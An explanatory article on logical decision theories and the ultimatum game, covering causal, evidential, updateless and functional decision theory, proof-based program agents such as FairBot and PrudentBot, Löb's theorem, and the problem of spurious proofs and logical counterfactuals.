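# Logical decision theories and the ultimatum game: how they compute outcomes, and why two such agents have no agreed solution

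## What is the ultimatum game, and what is a logical decision theory?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game for two players who meet once. An experimenter puts up $10, and one player, the Proposer, makes a single offer of part of it to the other, the Responder. If the Responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Economists use the game as a minimal model of bargaining. In the textbook solution, the Responder accepts any offer, so the Proposer offers almost nothing.

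Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice under which that solution no longer follows. Under LDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computer engineer Wei Dai and a few others have developed the idea since about 2009. Against an opponent who can predict its decisions, an LDT agent may do well to refuse money that a textbook economic agent would take. Nobody has yet derived how two LDT agents should split the $10.

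### The $10 and the used car

Offers come in whole dollars, from $1 to $9. The offer is the amount the Responder would receive, so an offer of $4 leaves the Proposer $6. Each player wants as much money as possible and does not care what the other gets.

Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* gives an everyday example with the same structure as the game. One person in town has a used car to sell, and one person wants to buy it. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Any price from $5,001 to $7,999 leaves both better off. The sale creates $3,000 of value at any of these prices, and the price only determines how they split it. At $5,001, the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $2,999. Competition would narrow the range if there were many buyers and sellers. With only one of each, if the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller is in the position of a Responder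 with a $1 offer, and can accept a tenth of the gain or get nothing. Unlike Responders in the game, real car sellers can make counteroffers and have reputations to protect. Yudkowsky thinks the game fits union negotiations even better, since the union can shut the company down and there is no market of competing offers.

### The textbook answer

The standard way to solve the game is backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working back. The Responder moves last, and gets x dollars by accepting an offer of x or nothing by refusing. Since x is at least 1, the Responder does better by accepting any offer. The Proposer can predict this, and keeps 10 − x dollars, which is largest when x is 1. So the Proposer offers $1 and keeps $9, and the Responder accepts. This is the usual account of what rational players would do, though people in experiments often refuse such offers.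 Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, attributes the one-sided result to the one-sided rules, and notes that the result can be less one-sided when the Responder is able to make a counteroffer.

Backward induction picks one solution from many candidates. To describe the ones it rejects, we need the term *policy*, which means a full plan of what a player does in every situation it could face (game theorists usually call it a strategy). The Proposer's policy is a single number, the amount it offers. The Responder's policy must include a reply to each of the nine possible offers, even though it will receive only one. With two possible replies to each offer, there are 2⁹ = 512 policies to choose from, such as "accept everything" or "accept $5 or more, refuse the rest".

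A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. Suppose the Responder's policy is to refuse anything under $5, and the Proposer offers $5. The Proposer cannot gain by offering less, because the Responder would refuse, or by offering more, because that would leave the Proposer with less. The Responder cannot gain either, because the offer is $5 and the policy already accepts it. These policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, show in a small version of the game that any division can be an equilibrium outcome. If the Responder accepts only that division, the Proposer can do no better than propose it, so even an offer of $9 can be part of a Nash equilibrium.

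Economists usually discard most of these equilibria because the threats behind them are not credible. A Responder who had planned to refuse $3 would do better to accept it if it were offered. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which every player's policy remains the best reply from each point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Of the Responder's 512 policies, only "accept everything" meets that standard.

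The lowest offer is $1 because an offer of zero would leave the Responder indifferent between accepting and refusing. Osborne and Rubinstein show that such a tie produces two subgame perfect equilibria instead of one. In the first, the Responder accepts even zero and gets zero, while in the second, the Responder refuses only zero and gets one unit.

The *disagreement point* is what the players get if bargaining fails, which in this game is nothing for either. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no player can gain without another losing. All nine accepted splits lie on it, because the shares always add up to $10, so an extra dollar for one player means a dollar less for the other. The disagreement point lies below it, since any of the nine deals would make both players better off. Efficiency therefore favors reaching a deal but doesn't determine which one.

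### Why causal and evidential reasoners both take the dollar

Backward induction assumes that the Responder, once the offer has been made, compares the effects of accepting with the effects of refusing. This is *causal decision theory* (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, given what is already settled. Accepting makes the Responder $1 richer, and refusing cannot improve an offer that has already been made.

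The main rival among philosophers is *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Evidential and causal theorists both maximise expected utility. For each available act a, they multiply the utility of every outcome o by the probability of o if the agent does a, add up the results, and pick the act with the highest total. They disagree about what "the probability of o if the agent does a" means. Evidential theorists use the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is the probability one would assign to o on learning that a had happened. Causal theorists use P(o | do(a)), in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, which is the probability of o if a is set directly, changing a's effects but nothing else.

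Yudkowsky concludes that two EDT players who know each other to be EDT players end up at the same $9 and $1. Before the Responder sees the offer, learning that it refuses $1 would be good news, because a Proposer who expects a refusal has reason to offer more. But an EDT agent also conditions on what it has observed. Once the Responder has seen a $1 offer, the probability of that offer is 1 whatever it does next, so refusing would be evidence only of losing a dollar.

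### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker

The dispute between CDT and EDT began with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with a 99% success rate sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave box A behind, and otherwise nothing. After the predictor has left, the agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A CDT agent takes both, because whatever is in box B, the two together hold $1,000 more. An EDT agent takes only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that it holds $1,000,000. Agents who take one box average $990,000, and agents who take both average $11,000.

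LDT agents also take one box, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that a good predictor must have some model of how the agent decides. The agent and the model are then like two calculators working out 6288 + 1048, which we expect to give the same answer. An LDT agent therefore compares the case where its decision procedure outputs "one box", both in its own head and in the predictor's model, with the case where it outputs "two boxes" in both. It does not consider a case where it takes both boxes but an accurate predictor foresaw one. It takes one box because the million is very probably there in the first case and not in the second.

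LDT and EDT can recommend different actions. Suppose a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent, at least on the simplest version of the theory, abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An LDT agent smokes because the lesion contains no model of the agent, so its presence does not depend on what the agent's procedure outputs. An LDT agent treats something as depending on its choice only if someone or something computes its decision, or a decent approximation to it; statistical correlation is not enough.

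Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a case in which both CDT and EDT agents do badly. An agent is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a ride to the city in return for an unenforceable promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. The agent values survival at $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps the money because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also keeps it because paying would only be evidence of being $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there.

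An LDT agent pays, and so gets the ride. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, a dialogue from an online encyclopedia, explains that a single computation of what the agent will do in the city determines both whether the driver takes the agent there and whether the driver gets paid. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a similar structure in central banking. A central bank benefits today if market participants believe that it will not bail out reckless institutions, but they are good at forecasting and know how convenient a bailout will look when the time comes.

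A Responder who is offered $1 is in much the same position as the hitchhiker who has reached the city. The other party has already acted on a prediction of what the Responder or hitchhiker would do now. Rejecting the $1, like paying the driver, now looks like a pure loss, even though it would have been good to be predicted to do it.

Many philosophers think that paying the driver is simply a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it is equivalent to taking one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The agent can see the million and still leaves the $1,000 behind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing their theory in 2018, holds that the rational choice there is to take both boxes, which guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who choose rationally leave with only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what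 agents do, not why they do it, so anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million. They add that a CDT agent with advance notice would gladly bind itself to take one box, and ask why it should need to. The dispute matters less for bargaining than it may seem to, because a Proposer who can predict a Responder's refusals has to take them into account whether they are rational or merely useful.

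### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

LDT has three main versions. Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (*Timeless Decision Theory*, 2010) adds to CDT's causal diagrams a node for the output of the abstract computation that the agent carries out. The agent chooses as if it were setting that node, but it still takes its observations into account before comparing its options.

Wei Dai published *updateless decision theory* first, posting *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong in August 2009, when Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before an observation and keeps to it afterward. In one of Dai's examples, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A timeless agent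 who has seen heads refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss, with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) separates two ideas in Dai's theory. The first is to choose whole policies instead of single acts, and the second is to treat the choice as the output of an algorithm instead of a physical event. An agent could choose whole policies and still reason causally about which one to pick.

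*Functional decision theory*, from the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the most general statement of logical decision theory. The agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) breaks the theory down into updatelessness plus an unusual notion of causality. Yudkowsky and Soares write their equations for single acts for simplicity, but they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy. They note in a footnote that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. The ultimatum game has two agents, and a Proposer choosing among nine offers needs to know how the Responder would reply to each, so it makes sense to analyze the game in terms of policies.

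An updateless LDT Responder chooses whichever of its 512 policies turns out best, given that the Proposer picks an offer by predicting that policy. The first step of the backward induction, in which the Responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, therefore fails. If the Responder's policy is to accept everything, the Proposer will offer $1. If its policy is to refuse low offers, the Proposer may offer more, or both players may end up with nothing. The driver in the desert follows a fixed rule, but a Proposer chooses its own policy, which the Responder may also be predicting. This leaves open the question of which policy each side should choose.

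## How does a logical decision theory compute what to do in a game?

An updateless agent lists every policy it could follow. For each policy, it works out what would happen if its program implemented that policy, both where the program runs and where someone predicts its behavior. It then adopts the policy with the best result and does what that policy prescribes in its situation.

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* sets this out in code. Dai treats the world as a program that calls the agent's program as a subroutine. In the example of the predictor who tosses a coin, the world program runs the agent on the input "heads" if the coin lands heads, and runs a predictor on the same agent with the same input if it lands tails. The agent reads the world program and traces how the final balance depends on its output in both places. Where it cannot be certain, it uses what Dai calls a "mathematical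 intuition" subroutine to assign probabilities to the consequences of each output. Dai did not know how to build such a subroutine and listed it as an open problem.

Dai's first version chose only an output for the input it had received. According to the LessWrong entry *updateless decision theory*, Dai then noticed that this can make agents fail to coordinate. Suppose an experimenter copies a program, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and pays each copy $10 if they name different letters, A or B. A program that chooses only its output for the number 1 has no reason to prefer either letter. If it chooses a whole policy instead, it can pick "A for 1, B for 2", and both copies get $10.

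### Acting on proofs

Working out what would follow from a policy is the hard part. One way to make it exact is to demand a proof. Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, developed a model of a *proof-based agent*, which searches for proofs of the form "if I follow this policy, I get this payoff" and acts on the best one it finds. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to express statements about what programs do. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein give, the agent proceeds as follows:

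1. List the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best payoff, go through the policies one at a time and check whether PA proves "if my program implements this policy, I get this payoff".
3. Adopt the first policy for which there is such a proof. If there is none, move down to the next payoff.
4. If the list of payoffs runs out, adopt the first policy on the list.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent defects, even against an exact copy of itself. If it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so defecting looks better whatever p is.

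In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) run the proof search on the same case. The agent first looks for a proof that an action yields a payoff of 3. It finds none for cooperating, since a cooperator never gets that much, and none for defecting, since its copy would defect too. It then tries 2. PA can prove that if the agent's program cooperates, so does the copy, and both get 2. The agent therefore cooperates without trying 1.

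The agent does not need a separate method for finding copies of itself in the world. If the other player's program looks different but provably gives the same output, the proof accounts for that. Nobody could run the full procedure, because it requires an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical algorithm. It also cannot handle uncertainty, and PA may be too weak to prove the necessary statements when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

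### Programs that read each other

Bargaining between two predictors raises that difficulty, and a *program game* is a clean way to study it. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. A *program equilibrium*, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a set of programs such that no player can gain by changing only their own program.

J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had already found a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so this is a program equilibrium. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot and point out that it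 is brittle, because two CliqueBots that differ only in how they were coded defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes.

Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. If both cooperate, each is right to do so because the other does too, and if both defect, neither has a proof that the other cooperates.

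### Löb's theorem and the two FairBots

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem states that

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In words, if PA can prove that P is true if PA proves it, then PA can prove P. PA cannot prove □P → P for every P, even though this only means that whatever PA proves is true. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent.

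Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

1. By reading the two programs, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. So PA proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves that □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Putting these together, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
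5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives this version for two cooperating programs: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Call this sentence S and mutual cooperation M. Suppose there were a proof of S. It would be a proof that if S is provable, then M. PA can check any finished proof, so it could also prove that S is provable. Together these would give a proof of M, and by step 4 above, a proof of M would make M true. PA has now shown that if S is provable, then M. This is S itself, so PA has proved S. Since S is provable, M follows.

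Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate. The result depends on what each program does when it finds a proof. If two programs instead defect when they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same argument shows that both defect. Two FairBots cooperate even if they have different code, are written in different programming languages, or use somewhat different proof systems. They also do not need an oracle, because a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough.

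### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although FairBot could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could have mutated and put its host in the hospital but did not, and nobody thinks the host should repay the virus by infecting friends.

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

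PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both conditions, it could not even cooperate with itself.

### Calculating the outcome in stages

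FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts, either against the agent itself or against certain simpler programs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it responds to the opponent's exact code. When two modal agents meet, exactly one outcome is consistent with both programs, and a computer can find it without searching for proofs.

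The calculation proceeds in stages, starting from 0. At each stage, "PA proves X" counts as true if X was true at every earlier stage. No stage comes before stage 0, so every statement of this form counts as true there, as it would if PA were inconsistent. The truth values of these statements determine each program's action at stage 0, the results determine stage 1, and so on. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* argues that the actions always stop changing eventually. Once X is false at some stage, "PA proves X" is false at all later stages, so each such statement can change at most once. The actions the two programs settle on are the ones they actually take.

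PrudentBot's condition about DefectBot must first be translated as "PA proves that, if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot". "PA is consistent" counts as false at stage 0 and true from stage 1 onward. The if-then statement is therefore automatically true at stage 0, and after that it is true only if the opponent defects against DefectBot.

In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, with the action of the program on the left of each match first.

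| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot still cooperates at stage 1, because the only earlier stage is 0, where the condition about DefectBot held automatically. To cooperate at stage 2, PrudentBot also needs the condition to hold at stage 1. It fails there, because PA counts as consistent at that stage and CooperateBot cooperated with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects from stage 2 onward. FairBot meets the condition at every stage, because it defects against DefectBot from stage 1 onward.

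This calculation gives the outcome for any pair of modal agents, but it does not determine which program a player should submit. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Even among modal agents, there is one called TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot does badly against it. Barasz and colleagues suspect that PrudentBot does well enough against the opponents one would expect to meet, but they know of no way to formalize this.

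### What would follow from an output the program does not give?

FairBot only needs to work out what its opponent does. An agent that compares its own policies must work out what would follow from each output its program might have given, even though the program is a fixed piece of mathematics with only one output. Statements about what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give are called *logical counterfactuals*. LDT relies on them throughout. For example, the case for refusing $1 depends on what the Proposer would have offered if the Responder's program had accepted everything.

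Ordinary logic works badly for statements about what would happen if an agent took an action, because in ordinary logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If an agent will not take a certain action, then "if I take it, I get nothing" and "if I take it, I get a million" are both true.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the "5-and-10" problem to show how this can go wrong. An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and keeps the one it takes. It knows its own code and the rules of the game. It searches for proofs that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure looks foolproof.

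To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose PA proves P. The agent will find the proof and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, PA proves P. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, getting $5 less than if it had taken the $10.

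LessWrong writers call such a proof *spurious*. It is logically valid but useless as a guide to action, since the $10 looks worthless only because the agent will not take it. Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first, gives another example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent there receives a proof from outside and acts on it if it is valid, so a malicious supplier can give it a spurious proof that a bad action is best.

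### Attempts to block spurious proofs

One idea is to look at short proofs first. This works in the simple version of 5-and-10 because the genuine proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very short. But if the rules are harder to analyze, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious proof can bypass the rules and stay short.

Another idea is to make the agent uncertain about what it will do. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't calculate probabilities conditional on taking it, because that would mean dividing by zero. Uncertainty avoids this problem, but the resulting expectations can still be absurd. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it would then be malfunctioning, so it always turns left.

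The agent could also learn by occasionally trying each action at moments it cannot predict, but an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a predictable one. A security guard might get away with a single random theft, but nobody would hire a guard whose policy was to steal. Similarly, a Responder that refused $1 only at unpredictable moments would learn that refusing costs a dollar, but not how much more a Proposer would offer to someone who predictably refuses.

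Vladimir Nesov suggested a patch known as "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it immediately takes that action. This would make the proven statement false, so if PA proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent therefore can never conclude that an action is worthless merely from a proof that it will not take that action.

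Searching from the highest payoff down has the same effect. If PA could prove that the agent does not take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to the best payoff on the list, since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent would find that proof at the start of its search. It would then take the $10, contradicting what PA proved, unless it had already found a proof that another action leads to the best payoff, in which case it would get that payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) proves that, for a simple class of agents, looking for the best payoff first for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best result.

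Benson-Tilsen has some reservations about this trick. The agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it might delete the code that does this if it could. It is also unclear how to adapt the trick to agents that reason with probabilities.

The guarantee has two other limits. First, it covers only agents that analyze themselves. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", when "High" would yield 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The proof search may recommend "Medium" for this program. PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets 3. Second, the guarantee assumes that PA can prove what each action leads to. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where it cannot. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent, and otherwise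 0. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it yields 10. If PA did prove this, the agent would take action 1, so PA could prove that the agent gets 10 and hence that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, even though action 1 would have yielded 10.

### Schwarz's criticism and a reply

Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, who defend functional decision theory, acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of it requires a nontrivial account of logical counterfactuals, which is still missing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers this a serious flaw and argues that we have no good model of what it means to suppose something mathematically impossible.

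Mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. On that approach, if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent could try to keep its ordinary arithmetic while supposing that its program gives a different output, but the arithmetic implies that the program does not, so the agent's probabilities would break the laws of probability. It is also unclear how much else should change. Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes it acts differently in one problem can assume that it still acts the same way in others. If not, the theory may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

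Schwarz wonders why the agent does not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is possible. Although Kocurek favors CDT, *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops this idea into a partial defense of the theory. Most agents do not know exactly which mathematical function describes how they decide. They could have had a different decision procedure, so they can suppose that theirs recommends one box without supposing anything impossible. Kocurek argues that this is enough to get the results the theory's defenders want in cases like Newcomb's problem.

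But this does not help an agent that knows its own source code and holds that knowledge fixed, as agents in program games do. For them, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's terms mean. We can work out what someone with a nonstandard logic would conclude without giving up our own logic, and the probabilities can remain coherent. Kocurek admits that there are a vast number of ways to reinterpret the terms, and that only context determines which are reasonable. This partly answers the charge of incoherence, but a Responder needs to know what the Proposer would have offered, and it can't calculate that until someone specifies which reinterpretations to use.

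Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theory outperforms its rivals. Someone who is already facing a blackmailer does better by paying a dollar than by accepting ruin. Refusing is better only if we also count the blackmail that a known refuser avoids. A reader objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a refuser, so no refuser would ever face that choice. Schwarz replied that the predictors in the examples are very reliable but not perfect, so they do sometimes blackmail refusers. He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory, but denies that this makes its advice rational. An engineer could instead build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying. A proud CDT Responder would likewise refuse $1, but only because it cared about something besides money.

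### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is the easy case

Whoever writes a FairBot has to decide which outcome it should look for. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is easy, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, and could have had at least 1 by defecting, so neither player would agree to aim for an outcome in which only they cooperate.

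Different payoffs can change this. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a version of the dilemma in which a lone defector gains so much that both players would do better on average by letting chance decide who exploits whom than by both cooperating. More generally, Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, and offer no insight into how to resolve it.

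In the ultimatum game, each player could submit a program that agrees to an offer of $5 if it finds a proof that the other player's program does too. By the same argument as for two FairBots, both programs would find the proof and make the deal. Two programs that looked for a deal at $2 would also succeed, as would two that looked for a deal at $8. But if the Proposer's program agrees only to $2 and the Responder's agrees only to $8, neither finds the proof it needs, and both players get nothing.

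## What happens when only one player uses a logical decision theory?

Under the right conditions, an LDT player facing a CDT player gets $9 in either role, because the CDT player takes the best deal that the LDT player's policy leaves open. By contrast, two programs that insist on different splits get nothing.

### An LDT Proposer and a CDT Responder

Suppose the Proposer is a proof-based agent that knows the code of a CDT Responder. The Proposer's policies are the nine possible offers. In Yudkowsky's account, it first checks whether any offer gets it $10, even though it has to give away at least $1.

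This first step finds no proof for any offer, assuming PA proves only truths. PA can prove from the rules that no offer leaves the Proposer with $10. If PA also proved "if I offer $3, I get $10", it could prove that the Proposer does not offer $3. But the Proposer would act on the first proof and offer $3, so PA would have proved something false. The same argument applies to every other offer. The step is still useful because, as in the 5-and-10 problem, searching from the highest payoff down rules out spurious proofs at the lower payoffs.

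The Proposer then looks for a proof that some offer gets it $9. The Responder's code accepts any offer of at least $1, so PA proves "if I offer $1, I get $9". The Proposer offers $1 and the Responder accepts. A CDT Proposer would also have offered $1, so LDT gives the Proposer no advantage here.

### A CDT Proposer and an LDT Responder

When a CDT Proposer faces an LDT Responder, the Proposer predicts how the Responder would reply to each of the nine offers and makes the one that leaves it with the most money. This is ordinary causal reasoning, because the offer causes the reply. According to Arbital, a CDT agent sees an LDT agent as "just a weird sort of environmental object" that turns down free money.

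Such a Proposer always makes the lowest offer that the Responder's policy accepts. Of the Responder's 512 policies, 256 accept $1 and therefore earn $1. Another 128 refuse $1 but accept $2, and earn $2. The number of policies halves with each extra dollar, down to the single policy that accepts only $9 and earns $9. The one remaining policy refuses every offer and earns nothing.

A proof-based updateless Responder searches through these policies. It finds no proof at $10, for the same reason as before. At $9, it finds a proof in PA that accepting only $9 succeeds, because the Proposer gets $1 by offering $9 and nothing by offering less. The Responder adopts that policy and the Proposer offers $9, which reverses the textbook split.

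The Responder has to be updateless for this to work. If the Responder treated a $1 offer as settled after seeing it, it would accept, and the Proposer would predict that. An updateless Responder would refuse the $1, so a Proposer that predicts accurately never offers it.

Arbital applies the same reasoning to a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat an unknown number of times. The LDT player cooperates in two out of every three rounds as long as its opponent always cooperates, and defects forever if the opponent defects even once. With the payoffs used earlier, a CDT opponent that always cooperates gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 every three rounds, while one that defects ends up with 3. The CDT opponent therefore cooperates, and the LDT player gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 every three rounds.

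Both searches are easy because the other player's response to each policy follows from the rules and that player's code. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves Newcomb's problem in the same way, deriving the payoff of each choice from the program for the world without analyzing the agent. This shortcut isn't available when the other player runs a similar search.

### What the $9 result assumes

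The Proposer has to know what it is facing. Arbital has the LDT Responder hold out for $9 only if it knows that the Proposer is certain about this. Suppose instead that the Proposer cannot tell LDT Responders from CDT ones. It thinks there is a probability q that the Responder is an LDT agent that refuses anything below t dollars. Offering t leaves the Proposer with 10 − t for certain. Offering $1 gets it $9 only if the Responder uses CDT, which is worth 9(1 − q) on average. It therefore offers t only if

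10 − t > 9(1 − q), or t < 1 + 9q.

The Responder can get $9 only if q is above 8/9. If q is one half, it can get $5 but not $6, so an updateless Responder that knew this would adopt a policy of accepting only offers of $5 or more. CDT Responders would also get $5, because the Proposer might be facing an LDT agent.

The offer also has to depend on the Responder's policy. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a forum post, recommends refusing anything less than half. A commenter replies with the example of a bot that always offers 5%, which is 50 cents out of $10 if we ignore the whole-dollar rule. The bot makes the same offer whatever the Responder's policy is, so policies that accept it earn 50 cents and the rest earn nothing. Even an updateless Responder should therefore take the money.

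A Proposer might also deliberately ignore the Responder's policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a player who refuses to adjust to the other side's demands for fear of exploitation can't be confident that the other side will adjust to that player's demands.

### A device that accepts only $9

The same issue arises with the roles reversed. Suppose a Proposer faces a device that accepts $9 and refuses everything else. If the device's code is treated as fixed, the proof search selects an offer of $9, since this gets the Proposer $1 and any other offer gets it nothing. But if Proposers are known to do this, anyone who expects to be a Responder can profit by building such a device, or by rewriting their own program to act like one.

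Yudkowsky therefore suggests that if you believe someone designed the device, you offer it $9 with a probability of at most 55%. Its builder then gets at most 0.55 × $9 = $4.95 on average, just under the $5 from an even split. (The exact break-even probability is 5/9, or about 55.6%.) The Proposer also loses, averaging at most 55 cents instead of $1 if the device refuses all other offers. The calculation assumes that $5 is the fair amount.

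If nobody designed the device, Yudkowsky thinks the Proposer should treat it as part of the environment. His example is a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A farmer who refused a poor harvest would just have less to eat, because a field's yield does not depend on a prediction of what farmers will accept.

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* bases an objection on this distinction. In its version of the game, both players name a whole number of dollars, and each gets what they named if the total is $10 or less. Otherwise, both get nothing. A rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9 against an LDT agent, which names $1. An LDT agent in the rock's place would average at most $5, since it would be playing a symmetrical game against an agent just like itself. Building a robot that always names $9 would not help, because its opponent, though it gives in to a natural rock, would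 not give in to a robot built for that purpose.

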